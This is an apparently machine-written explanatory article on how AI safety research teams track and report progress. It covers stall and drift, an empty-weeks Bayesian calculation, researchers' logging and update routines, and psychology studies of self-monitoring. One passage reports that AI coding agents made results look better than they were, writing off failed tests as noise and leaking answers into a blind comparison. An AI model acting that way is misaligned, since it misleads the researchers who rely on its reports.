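# Progress tracking and reporting in AI safety research teams

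## What progress tracking means in research

Progress tracking in research means recording what a project has done and found, and comparing that record with what the project set out to do. Research groups use it to plan, to decide pay, and to notice early when a project has stalled. AI safety groups, which study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use much the same tools as other laboratories, such as dated notes, weekly messages to a supervisor, goals with deadlines, and reports to funders. Their particular difficulty is that many of their goals concern AI systems more capable than any they can test, so a project can run for a year without an experiment that settles whether it is working.

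### What teams record, and who reads it

"Progress" covers at least four quantities. Effort is the hours, money and computing time a team puts in. Output is the countable things it produces, such as papers, code and finished experiments. Information gained is the change in what the team believes about its question, and some researchers choose tasks by how much information they expect to gain per unit of time. The fourth is movement toward the goal, which people care about most and which is the hardest to measure.

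People mostly track effort and output because those are the things they can track. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, concluded in *Measuring Performance* (1997) that spending shows how much research is going on but does not reliably indicate its results, and that research output has no primary indicator. Pappas and Remer had pointed out in *Measuring R&D Productivity* (1985) that the return on a company's research department might take one or two decades to arrive. They added that many researchers thought measurement could itself lower productivity, but companies went on measuring with admittedly crude methods.

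A research team can produce a lot of output without getting closer to its goal. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Dunbar describes a year he spent inside four molecular biology laboratories at a major US university. One project there led to two publications, but the scientists did not reach their goal of discovering what a component of a gene does. It can also be unclear what to count as output. In the *understanding trust project update*, an alignment researcher accounting for a year's funding mentions a paper that was both an input to the project and an output of it. The draft predated the project, and two of the mentees ended up as co-authors. Even the people who build a research tool may not know whether it has helped research move toward its goal. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that score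 AI models on some safety property. The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure and guide progress, but often did not know whether anyone was using them.

What goes into a record depends on who reads it. A research log is a dated running record of what a researcher tried, what happened and what comes next, and it may have no reader except its author. The same is true of a weekly review, in which a researcher checks whether current work still serves the project's goal. A weekly update goes to a supervisor or a team. Third Bit's *Managing the Work*, a lesson on running small software teams, recommends dividing it into progress, plans and problems. Everyone reads the progress and plans beforehand, and the meeting covers the problems. Teams may also set milestones (a stated result due by a stated date) or OKRs, which pair a goal in words with a few measurable results. A status report is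 for people outside the project, such as executives, funders or a board.

Funders differ considerably in how closely they monitor projects. The standard US federal form, described in NSF's *Research Performance Progress Reports*, may be due quarterly, twice a year or annually. It covers what the project did and what it learned, and explicitly invites reports of negative findings and unmet goals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks more often. Under *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears against milestone reports. Grantees also typically speak to a sponsor at the institute every month and must warn of delays. This requires many calls, since the first cohort has 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

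Progress reports become less detailed and arrive later the further their readers are from the research. This is fine to some extent, because distant readers make coarser decisions. A researcher can drop an experiment the next day, while a funder mostly chooses whether to renew a grant. The delay becomes a problem when these slower reports are the only place where anyone asks whether the project still makes sense.

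Dunbar found that the weekly lab meeting gave a much more accurate picture of a laboratory's thinking than lab books, interviews or papers did, and that scientists often could not remember the steps that had led them to a concept. This suggests that a record made alone misses reasoning that colleagues' questions draw out. Dunbar was studying where ideas came from, not how well projects were going, so his findings don't show that researchers should stop keeping logs.

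### Stall and drift

A project can go wrong without obvious signs in two ways. It can stall, which means that work continues but no longer produces information relevant to the project's goal. It can also drift, which means that work produces results, but they no longer serve the project's original goal.

Suppose two researchers are building a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a language model as it writes and raises a flag when the model is deceiving its user. By week five, the probe catches 72% of the deceptive answers in their test set. They then try another layer of the model, more training data, and a different learning rate. By week twelve they have completed and logged forty more runs, but the score has stayed between 70% and 74%. They know no more about whether a probe can catch deception than they did in week five, and they couldn't say what they would do differently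 if the next run scored 70% instead of 74%.

Now suppose the score had climbed from 72% to 96%. The test set consists of answers in which a model was told to state falsehoods about geography and history, and the pair have become very good at detecting false sentences on those subjects. They release the dataset, write a paper and start on a French version. All of this is real output, and other people may find it useful, but it is drift, because the pair are no closer to the deception detector they set out to build. A detector of false sentences would miss a model that deceives with true ones and would flag an honest model that is mistaken.

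Counting outputs would eventually reveal the stalled project, but it would make the drifting one look like a success. Someone reading the log can spot a stall by looking at what the team learned rather than how busy it was. To notice drift, they have to compare the latest result with the goal as the pair wrote it in week one.

Both also happen within days. In Third Bit's teaching example, a team leader, Jess, agrees on three weeks of work with two colleagues. The following Monday, one of them is rewriting code that was never on the list. The other has been stuck for two days on a problem he hasn't mentioned because he didn't want to look as if he couldn't handle it. Once Jess knows about the problem, fixing it takes thirty minutes.

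A team that tracks progress with existing safety benchmarks can easily drift into measuring general capability instead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's behaviour from unsafe ones. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge (the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones) had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A second score calculated from the same answers, the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A team with a milestone in balanced accuracy could probably meet it by switching to a more knowledgeable model, without learning anything about safety. The second score is also a poor milestone on its own, because a model that labels every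 record safe gets full marks.

A change of direction isn't always drift. Teams sometimes find better questions than the ones they started with, and they should be free to pursue them. The US federal format requires prior written approval for significant changes in a project or its direction. A team of three doesn't need that much process, but it can follow the same principle by having someone decide to change the goal and write down the new one.

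### Why research is harder to track than production

A factory manager knows roughly how many units a working line makes in a day, so a bad day stands out, but research has no such rate. In one of the laboratories he studied, Dunbar followed four projects under the same award-winning senior scientist. Two led to discoveries, one failed, and one had made no significant progress when he finished collecting data. When he began following the two successful projects, neither he nor the scientists realised that a discovery was coming.

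Some fields generate enough attempts to make counting them useful. *An Empirical Study of Resource Allocation in Research Labs* (Zhuo, 2025) used public data on nearly one million experimental trials across more than 300,000 structural biology projects to infer how laboratories divide their trials among projects. Roughly, they favour the projects with the best record so far, and give extra weight to those they know little about. An AI safety team with three projects and no agreed definition of a trial has far less data to work with.

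Early results can also disappear as more data comes in. The audit of agent benchmarks at first found an apparent trade-off across seven models, in which those that did well on one safety measure tended to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A team writing a weekly update at the seven-model stage would have reported the trade-off as a finding in good faith.

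Some experiments are worth running even if they fail. Boris the Brave, an independent researcher on sabbatical, dropped several projects quickly and published those that still had something to teach, mostly negative results, in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025). Surprises are also routine in good laboratories. At four meetings of one lab, Dunbar and a student classified the results from 70 experimental conditions: 22 came out as the scientists expected, 18 did not, and 30 were exploratory, with no prediction. The unexpected results drew 176 exchanges among those present, compared with 23 for the expected ones. A tracking system that gave credit only for confirmed predictions would have missed most of what the lab wanted to discuss.

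Effort is a poor measure of progress. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, examined 776,721 applications for a major type of US biomedical grant. Applicants who eventually won funding had failed about as many times in a row as those who never did, and their first attempts had scored about the same. But the gap between one failure and the next kept shrinking only among the eventual winners, a difference already visible at the second failure. To explain this, Yin and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which an applicant builds each attempt from parts, either rewriting a part or reusing the best version from the last few attempts. An applicant who looks back over too few attempts loses good versions and so makes more changes, many of them unnecessary. Grant applications get a clear verdict every time and research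 projects do not, so the timing of failures may not be a useful early sign in research, but effort is probably a poor measure of progress there too.

The person who knows most about a research project is usually the one who runs it, writes the report and wants the funding to continue. It is well documented that people on software projects soften bad news when they report to their superiors. Economists treat this as a problem of contract design. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) ask how to pay for a project in several stages when only the worker can see whether an intermediate stage has succeeded. In their best contract, the funder guarantees funding until a set date. A worker who reports progress at that date gets a relatively short final deadline, which penalizes false reports of progress.

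A simpler count stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Third Bit warns of a current example, in which AI task-management tools favour closing many small issues over fixing a few deep problems because the small ones produce more visible output.

### The empty-weeks calculation

How much should several weeks in a row without a notable result worry a supervisor? Suppose a live project, one that can still reach its goal, has a 0.2 probability of producing a notable result in any given week, while a dead project has a 0.02 probability. A negative result counts as notable if it rules something out. At the start, the supervisor thinks the project is live with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3.

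A live project has an empty week with probability 0.8, and a dead project has one with probability 0.98. By Bayes' rule, each empty week multiplies the odds that the project is live by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82.

| Empty weeks in a row | Chance of this if live | Chance of this if dead | Probability the project is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 41% | 92% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 17% | 85% | 0.32 |
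| 12 | 7% | 78% | 0.17 |

Suppose the team has agreed to review any project whose probability of being live falls below one third. After seven empty weeks the probability is 0.36, and an eighth triggers the review. A supervisor who relies on a quarterly report doesn't find out until week 13. By then the probability is 0.14, and the team has spent another five weeks on a project that is probably dead.

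Eight weeks without results justify a review, but not, by themselves, stopping the project. A live project still has a 17% chance of producing nothing in that time. Out of 100 such projects, 70 live and 30 dead, about 12 live ones and 26 dead ones would reach week eight with no results. Stopping all of them would end 12 live projects, while reviewing each one takes perhaps an afternoon. The reviewer also knows things the formula leaves out, for instance that the team spent the first six weeks building equipment and nobody expected results.

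The numbers are guesses, and changing them changes when the rule triggers. If a live project yields a notable result in only one week out of ten, the rule triggers in week 19. If the supervisor starts 90% confident, it triggers in week 15. This is a good reason to write the guesses down at the start, since by week eight almost any researcher can find grounds for thinking the project was always going to be slow.

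*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) studies a similar problem as a game in which a risky option pays off at random times, at a rate that is either high or low, and the players do not know which. Keller and Rady find an "encouragement effect", an extra incentive to keep experimenting that someone working alone would not have. A team may therefore have good reasons to set its threshold lower than a lone researcher would.

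The calculation also assumes that "notable" means the same thing every week. One notable result multiplies the odds by ten (0.2 divided by 0.02). If a researcher on a dead project has eight empty weeks and then reports a minor finding as notable in the ninth, a supervisor who accepts the report will raise their estimate from 0.32 to 0.82 and cancel the review.

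## Weekly reviews and research logs in alignment research

A supervisor who judges a project by its notable results has to trust the researcher to report them accurately and to notice when there are none. Several people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have published their routines for doing both.

Alignment researchers who recommend weekly reviews and research logs are drawing on their own experience. Psychologists have run experiments on recording and reporting progress, but nobody has tested these particular routines. The advice also comes from people whose research went well. Others may have kept the same logs without success, and they are less likely to write a guide.

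### Reviewing one's own work

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He has supervised more than twenty papers, and much of his advice is for new researchers. He writes down goals at three levels: the purpose of the whole project, which lasts for months; a sub-goal for the current part of the work, which takes weeks; and an objective for the next few days. For the deception probe in the earlier example, the top goal would be a working deception detector. The sub-goal might be a probe that does better than asking the model whether it lied, and the objective might be to finish a test set by Friday.

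Nanda recommends checking the current task against these goals at least once a day, and spending longer on it once a week. His questions for the weekly review are roughly these:

- What is my goal right now, and what progress have I made towards it?
- What has taken the most time, and what has blocked me?
- What mistakes have I made, and how could I avoid repeating them?
- What am I confused about, and am I missing something?

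He finds that people can often think of something better to do as soon as they stop to ask, but that nothing in an ordinary working day prompts them to ask. The question about the goal is the most likely to reveal drift, but someone who answers it from memory will probably describe their current work.

He keeps a research log of findings, which can be a chat channel, and a "highlights" document of the most interesting results, which makes it easier to spot connections between them. He also suggests a running list of what the researcher believes to be true, with the experiments that support each belief. Before running an experiment, a researcher can write down why it seems like the right one, and later check whether that judgement was good. A dated log also shows which claims a researcher made before seeing the data and which after.

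Nanda also suggests logging time, but only for a day or two every so often, to find waste such as a tedious task that a short script could do. He warns against using the log as a reason to feel guilty. One reader asked what categories he uses, because research tasks are hard to classify. That difficulty matters less if the log is only for finding waste.

For people moving on from practice exercises to full projects, Nanda recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks. Each sprint ends with a post-mortem of an hour or two, in which the researcher asks what they learned and what they would do differently. By default, they then move on to another project unless the current one looks really promising. In most workplaces, by contrast, a project continues until somebody argues for stopping it.

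That default would be too harsh for slow research. In the empty-weeks example, a live project had a 0.2 chance of producing a notable result each week, and so a 64% chance of producing nothing in two weeks. A researcher who dropped every project after one empty two-week sprint would drop most live projects. Research in Nanda's field moves faster. He tells beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes when experiments allow it, so two empty weeks there are much stronger evidence that something is wrong. His beginners are also mainly trying to learn to do research, and they still learn something from a dropped project. However, he warns that people who switch constantly, without exploring anything properly, learn nothing.

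The right question for a review depends on the stage of the work. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) separates exploring a problem from testing a hypothesis about it. While exploring, researchers should ask whether they are getting enough information per unit of time. When testing a hypothesis, they should ask what they are learning and whether it is relevant.

Researchers who are still exploring have no hypothesis against which to judge relevance. A strict test of relevance would make them discard an odd result that might have become the real subject of the project. But once they have a hypothesis, they can easily keep learning things about a model that have no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true, and they won't notice if they only ask how much they are learning.

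Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are testing when they are still exploring. They feel they should have a clear plan and see the lack of one as failure, although working out what is going on can easily take more than half of a project. Still, after five hours without learning anything new, he would try a different approach, and after two days he would seriously consider changing direction. A supervisor who gets weekly updates would hear too late to enforce these limits, so researchers have to do it themselves. One reader of his post now copies advice like this into the instructions for AI research assistants, but has not yet measured whether it helps.

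### Reporting to a supervisor

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, relies much more on other people seeing the work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) describes what he expects from collaborators, especially junior ones, who run experiments on language models. If he and a very good collaborator decide one day that an idea is worth trying, the collaborator tells him the next day whether it worked. In the weekly one-to-one meeting, 30 or even 60 minutes should feel too short to discuss all the results, so that the collaborator has to pick out the ones that affect a decision.

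These expectations shape the experiments. Perez wants frequently repeated runs to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next. He makes exceptions for experiments that can't be made shorter or that take a lot of work to build. He roughly weights getting ideas to work quickly at 70% of what makes a strong collaborator, and driving the project's direction at 20%.

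Between meetings, each collaborator posts an update in the project's chat channel after every full day of work. It covers what they did last and how it went, what they will do next, and what is blocking or worrying them. Perez might take up to a week to reply to a message, but he can skim the updates for signs that somebody is stuck or working on the wrong thing. Without the updates, the weekly meeting would be his main chance to save people time.

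Researchers bring plots and a ranked list of next steps to the meeting, because supervisors find it easier to judge a list than to come up with one. He also asks for a private conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, to catch problems nobody has thought to raise.

One fairly detailed account of what a weekly meeting catches is Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), which describes three months in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kane's group presented its experiments to two mentors every Thursday, in just under an hour. "Thursday was where experiments went to die and then be reborn again," Kane writes. It was sometimes crushing to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start, but a weekly meeting finds such a mistake within days.

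Kane also regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. Kane kept making the same errors in setting up experiments, even after resolving not to repeat them, and some otherwise solid experiments had to be rerun. Kane doesn't think this set the work back much, but people tend to miss repeated errors in weekly meetings because each one looks minor when it comes up and nobody has a list of the earlier ones.

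Since Perez wrote his advice, AI coding agents have made it much easier to produce a lot of results. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher quoted in Willison (2026), used to put together a rough test himself or ask a student to run one. He now gets a first answer from a coding agent and a few days of computing time, with almost no human effort. If a next-day answer takes so little effort, it is weaker evidence of how well a researcher is doing.

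It may also be wrong. Kane once supervised four serious experiments at a time, with agents doing the coding, and all four had critical logical flaws. Two at a time was manageable. The agents also made results look better than they were. If a test passed in two cases out of four, an agent might attribute the failures to noise. When Kane asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, the agent would often give the reviewer a file whose name contained the answer. Kane was using models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, a supervisor who sees thirty plots in a weekly review should probably ask which ones the researcher has checked by hand.

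### Keeping a whole project in view

In larger teams, the problem is more often that someone else has the information a researcher needs than that the researcher fails to notice a stall. In *How I've run major projects*, Kuhn (2025) explains how he coordinates large technical efforts at Anthropic, many of them engineering projects such as getting a training run started or finding out why a computing cluster's network is slow.

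Each project has one shared document that anybody can read. It states the project's goal and how that goal fits into the company's larger ones, lists who is working on what, and gives intermediate goals with target dates. It also holds the meeting notes, weekly updates, and biggest open questions. On most big projects Kuhn ranks these questions, and the ranked list more or less becomes the project's list of priorities.

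For an ordinary project, Kuhn expects the organiser to spend under an hour setting up the paperwork, then 30 minutes each week in a meeting and 15 to 30 minutes writing an update. This doesn't include the rest of the job, such as delegating work and helping people who are stuck. In a crisis, he clears his calendar and spends at least six hours a day organising. He spends much of that time asking people for updates, digesting them and asking again. He also looks over the priorities several times a day, often without changing them.

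Kuhn calls this running a fast OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). He thinks it is worth the time because getting complete information was usually the hard part of these projects. In one case, chips for a training run performed worse than expected, and the partner company that supplied the computing power assigned a large group to work on the problem. It turned out that Anthropic had given the partner an outdated benchmark, so the partner's engineers were making the wrong improvements. To shorten delays between the two companies, Kuhn held calls with his counterpart at 9am and 6pm every day. If they had exchanged weekly reports, a misunderstanding like this could have wasted a week of many people's work.

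In another of his projects, the team listed all the work they thought they had to do before releasing a new implementation of a model. From the list, they could see three months before launch that the schedule would be very tight, and another team lent them someone who sped things up. But they had badly underestimated a few parts of the work and did not check their progress against the plan often enough, so they were still very rushed at the end.

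Research teams usually can't get three months' warning this way. Kuhn says that many research projects are hard to plan more than a couple of weeks ahead, and that later milestones can be vague or left out. He often writes milestones as probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a technique works. His ranked list of open questions carries over to research better, because a team can write one without knowing what it will be doing in three months.

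Smaller alignment groups use lighter shared documents. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) describes a table with one row per experiment, recording its name, who is involved and whether it is in progress or done. Each row opens a page where the team quickly adds figures and thoughts, and the page can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow it. Someone who reads only the table can't tell whether a finished experiment taught the team anything. To address this, Hughes and Perez ask before an experiment starts what result they expect and whether learning it would be useful.

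Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents, began full-time work in 2025 and tried several of these habits. Members agreed to post daily goals and progress in personal "lab notes" channels and to write longer updates before weekly check-ins. They also set aside an hour a week for their most important uncertainties. Every few days they recorded how their view of each proposed project had changed, which they found moderately useful. They later reported keeping up only some of their planned practices. They also thought they had probably kept too many projects open for too long and run too few experiments, despite recording their thinking carefully.

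### Which step to do first

*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) works out the idea behind Kuhn's ranked list in more detail. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of his work. His alternative is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible by starting with the tasks from which he will learn the most per hour about whether the project can work.

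Suppose a project has two week-long steps, and both must succeed. One has a 90% chance of success and the other 40%. If a step fails, the team finds out at the end of that week and stops.

| | Riskier step first | Safer step first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weeks of work | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Chance that the first week ends in success | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that the project works, given that success | 90% | 40% |
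| Chance that the project works overall | 36% | 36% |

The team always spends a week on the first step, and spends a second week only if that step works. Doing the riskier step first saves half a week on average without changing the chance of success.

Starting with the safer step is the worse order, but it produces better-looking weekly updates. The team can report a success nine times out of ten, although that success only raises the project's chances from 36% to 40%. If the team starts with the riskier step, it will usually report a failure, but that failure saves it a week of work. Supervisors who reward completed steps therefore encourage researchers to leave the risky part until last.

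When the steps take different amounts of time, the team should start with the one that has the highest chance of failure per hour of work. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task's failure rate is 0.2 per hour (0.1 divided by half an hour) and the hard one's is 0.15 per hour (0.6 divided by four hours), so the easy task should go first. If the hard task took only two hours, its rate would be 0.3 per hour and it should go first.

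Steinhardt says that with many tasks this method would mean comparing every possible order, but sorting the tasks by failure chance per hour is enough, because swapping any two neighbouring tasks that are out of that order lowers the expected time.

All this assumes that a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. Steinhardt also considers the case where it can become apparent at any moment, at a constant rate λ. A task that takes time T and succeeds with probability p then has λ = −ln(p)/T. This gives about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the four-hour one, which narrowly reverses the order. He thinks neither assumption is quite right and that people can't estimate these probabilities well, so close calls aren't worth much thought.

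He expects a larger gain from finding quick ways to learn about a step before doing it. In the two-week example, suppose a one-day check catches half of the cases in which the riskier step would fail. The team spends 0.2 weeks on the check, goes on to the risky step 70% of the time and reaches the safe step 40% of the time. The expected total is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.3 weeks, half a day less than without the check. One such check is to download a few thousand examples from a dataset and read some of them before setting up the whole dataset. Another is to build a system with a "cheating" version of a difficult component, which has access to the right answers, to find out whether the rest would work if that component were perfect.

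Miranda (2026), who teaches a research course at Stanford, similarly tells students to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Miranda calls this "vectoring", a term from the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein, and treats speed as a separate skill that can't make up for working on the wrong uncertainty.

Steinhardt's evidence is his own record. He made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed. He also describes spending months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason. He had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks, so he needed to stop and compare the failures rather than collect more.

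A commenter on Perez's post objects that Steinhardt's approach doesn't suit deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern AI. The commenter argues that abstract ideas in the field are hard, perhaps impossible, to disprove, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches little that generalises. Researchers should therefore, in the commenter's view, try many distinct approaches quickly to find one deep insight that does generalise. A reply adds that language model research has so many easy opportunities that someone who is badly stuck should usually work on something else.

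Steinhardt accepts much of the premise. He writes that a failed experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to carry out an idea, and that it gives little information by itself. He responds by asking why it failed, and rules out an approach only when he has a solid argument that it can't work. The disagreement is about how often a researcher can find that argument. In mathematics a single counterexample can be enough to rule out an approach. A neural network may fail because of a wrong idea, a wrong learning rate or a bug, and it can take longer to find out which than to try something else. It therefore makes sense to log the reason for each failure, or "unknown" when nobody knows it. A long run of unknowns is a good reason to change approach. Researchers can also choose work whose failures are easier to interpret. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes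 moving his team towards proxy tasks, which are testable tasks whose results stand in for progress towards a distant goal.

### Two updates about the same week

Kuhn's rule for weekly updates is to write what you accomplished or learned, not that you worked on something. The table below applies this rule to the stalled deception probe, using two invented updates for week nine. The probe's score has barely moved since week five.

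| | Hides the stall | Exposes the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve the deception probe. | A probe that flags when a model is deceiving its user (copied from week one). |
| Last | Six more runs. Finished testing learning rates and doubled the training data. Best score is now 74%, up from 72%. | Six runs, all between 71% and 74%. We've done 23 runs since week five and all of them scored between 70% and 74%. The best catches six more answers than the week-five probe, out of 300. |
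| Learned | Layer 20 looks best so far. | Layer, learning rate and amount of data make little difference. We mostly knew that by week seven. |
| Next | Try two more layers and a larger training set. | Stop tuning. Spend one day reading the 84 answers that the week-five probe missed. If they have nothing in common, we suggest dropping this method. |
| Blockers | None. | We don't know why the score stopped rising. Could we have an hour on Tuesday? |

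Everything in the left-hand column is true, and it follows Kuhn's rule by reporting a specific improvement and something the pair learned. But 74% is the best of 23 attempts, and picking the best would probably produce a small rise even if none of the changes had helped. The goal has also narrowed to improving the probe, and two percentage points count as progress by that standard.

The right-hand column compares the results since week five, including this week's, with the original goal. Its next step is short and could end the project, the kind of step Steinhardt would do first. It would take perhaps ten minutes longer to write, mostly to look up old results.

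A supervisor could work out the same thing from the left-hand version by rereading the update from week five, but most won't. Perez asks for full context in every update because he is involved in so many projects that he often forgets the details of the last experiment discussed.

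## Experiments on recording and reporting one's own progress

Psychologists have run many randomised trials on whether people do better when they record their progress and show it to somebody. Most of the participants were trying to lose weight, exercise more or manage an illness. A few were academics who wanted to write more, and they are the closest comparison to AI safety researchers.

### Boice's academic writers

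In *Procrastination, busyness and bingeing* (1989), the psychologist Robert Boice tested whether brief daily writing sessions would help new faculty members who procrastinated. Writing guides still repeat the result, usually with the figures from Get a Life, PhD's *Ten ways to write every day* (2012). One group continued to write occasionally, in big blocks of time, and averaged 17 pages in a year. A second group, which wrote daily and kept a record, averaged 64 pages. A third did the same but also answered to someone every week, and averaged 157.

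By these figures, writing daily and keeping a record nearly quadrupled output, and adding accountability multiplied it by a further 2.5. But the second group started both habits together, so the figures don't show how much the record contributed.

It isn't clear what the second group recorded. Sword (2016), who went back to Boice's papers in *Write every day!*, describes this group as logging its writing time. According to Krashen (2002), in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*, the group did not track how much it wrote, and its output declined over the year while the third group's held steady. Both may be right if the second group logged minutes but not pages. In that case, the third group both counted pages and had a visitor, so the gap between 64 and 157 isn't due to accountability alone.

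The visitor was Boice himself, who turned up unannounced twice a week to look at people's charts and prod them to keep writing. He had also picked the participants, recruiting ten of the 14 chronic procrastinators he had identified in an earlier study of 108 new faculty at his university. The pages they produced were rough drafts. Sword concludes that ten hand-picked people became unusually productive while an energetic colleague supervised them closely, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the writing guides. A researcher who already runs experiments every day probably has less to gain than these procrastinators did.

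The gains also seem to depend on the visits continuing. Boice and Turner (1987), in *Faculty Developers as Facilitators of Scholarly Writing*, report results for 24 people in another writing study. Those who received follow-up visits wrote 10.2 pages a week after one month and 7.1 after two years. Those who didn't fell from 6.5 pages to 1.5. After one month, both groups rated their satisfaction with their writing at 7.8 out of 10, so a supervisor who only asked how satisfied they were would not have learned that one group was writing about one and a half times as much as the other.

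Boice and Turner found something similar in writing support groups. Members most valued groups that shared project ideas and met often, but these features did not necessarily raise output. Output rose more in groups that expected everyone to bring samples of work in progress. Perez's collaborators do much the same by bringing plots to their weekly meeting.

### Paying people to fill pages

In 1983, Boice published an earlier experiment on what happens when people have to meet a quota. The volunteers were academics who complained of difficulty finishing their writing. Boice randomly assigned them to three groups. The first two began by writing only when they felt like it. The first group then agreed to write three pages in each of five sessions a week, and anyone who missed the quota had to give $15 to an organisation they despised. The second group then wrote on a schedule with no quota or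 penalty. The third agreed to write nothing for ten weeks.

All of them also counted their new ideas, defined as ideas original to the writer and useful for a writing project. Krashen read the idea counts off Boice's graph and divided them by the number of pages written.

| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.09 | – |
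| Writing when in the mood | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Regular sessions | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Regular sessions with quota and penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

The penalty group wrote about three and a half times as many pages as the regular writers but had only a little over twice as many ideas. Their average of 3.2 pages was just above the quota, and Krashen suspects that they wrote just enough to avoid paying. This is Goodhart's law again, though a mild case, since they still had more ideas per day than anyone else. Boice asked people to list only their first four ideas each day, so some of the penalty group's ideas may not have been counted, and nobody checked whether the ideas were any good.

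Every participant kept these records and met Boice once a week, including those who wrote only when they felt like it. That group still wrote less than half a page a day, and a schedule roughly tripled output. The experiment can't show what recording and reporting add, because nobody went without them, but they clearly weren't enough to get that group writing.

According to Sword, 15 of the 42 people who started also dropped out, and 14 of them mainly blamed the nuisance of charting and listing. Ten of the 15 were in the group that wasn't allowed to write. Nine people finished in each group, so that group lost more than half its members, and those who stayed may not have been typical. People who had agreed not to write had little to record and little reason to keep a log. If a research team asks everyone for the same detailed record, the people who get least out of it will probably stop first.

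### Attempts to repeat the result

Sword writes that nobody has replicated Boice's studies, but *A program for writing* says that Tara Gray, who runs writing programmes for academics, has confirmed them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a replication. In a study that Gray and colleagues published in 2018, more than 90 faculty members and graduate students wrote for 30 minutes a day, four days a week, and were accountable to other people for doing so. TAA's *Triple your scholarly productivity by writing daily* (2020) reports that they went from finishing two manuscripts a year to finishing nearly six.

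That figure compares the participants with their own past. Some probably joined because they had a half-written paper they were determined to finish, and would have sped up anyway. This seems unlikely to explain a threefold rise, but the comparison can't separate it from the effect of the programme, or the effect of daily writing from that of accountability.

Sword asked 1,323 academics, research students and other university writers in fifteen countries about their writing habits. Among 100 successful academics, most of them chosen as exemplary writers, 12.8% wrote or aimed to write every weekday. Among the other 1,223, mostly people who had signed up for writing workshops, the figure was 11.5%. So most successful academics don't need Boice's routine, though it might still help people who are badly stuck. Sword was also asking about daily writing, not about keeping records.

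Sword found that keeping a log of time and word counts made her more realistic about planning work. One colleague after another agreed to exchange logs with her every week, but each soon gave up and apologized. Boice's participants couldn't quit a weekly exchange as easily, because he came to their offices.

In the more recent *Shut Up & Write!® builds writing self-efficacy and self-regulation in early-career researchers* (2023), Proulx, Rubio and colleagues describe a twelve-week series of group writing sessions over Zoom for medical students and junior faculty, 37 of whom completed the first survey. From surveys before and after the series, they concluded that the sessions built confidence and self-regulation. Boice's satisfied writers are a reason not to infer much about output from those surveys.

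### What 138 trials found

Far more evidence comes from outside universities. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants in total. Each study randomly assigned people to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress or to a comparison group, and measured how often they monitored it and how well they did.

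The prompts had a very large effect on monitoring, 1.98 on the scale described below. Some of that comes from an assumption that comparison groups did no monitoring unless asked to. When the comparison group did some monitoring, the effect was 0.68. Harkin and colleagues argue that people often avoid information about their progress, especially when they suspect it is bad. If researchers do this too, a stalled team will be particularly reluctant to look up its old results.

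The effect on reaching the goal was much smaller, at 0.40. This number is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people in a comparison group walked 6,000 steps a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2,500, an effect of 0.40 would mean 1,000 extra steps. If step counts follow a bell curve, the average person who monitored their steps would take more steps than 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect.

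Even 0.40 may be too high, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.19, but Harkin and colleagues think the method overcorrects when results vary as much as these did. The 70 trials with at least 35 people per group gave 0.33, which is probably a fairer estimate.

Recording and reporting both went with larger effects. The last column below converts each effect in the same way as the step-count example.

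| How people monitored | Effect on reaching the goal | Share of comparison group that the average participant beats |
|---|---|---|
| In private, without reporting it | 0.19 | 58% |
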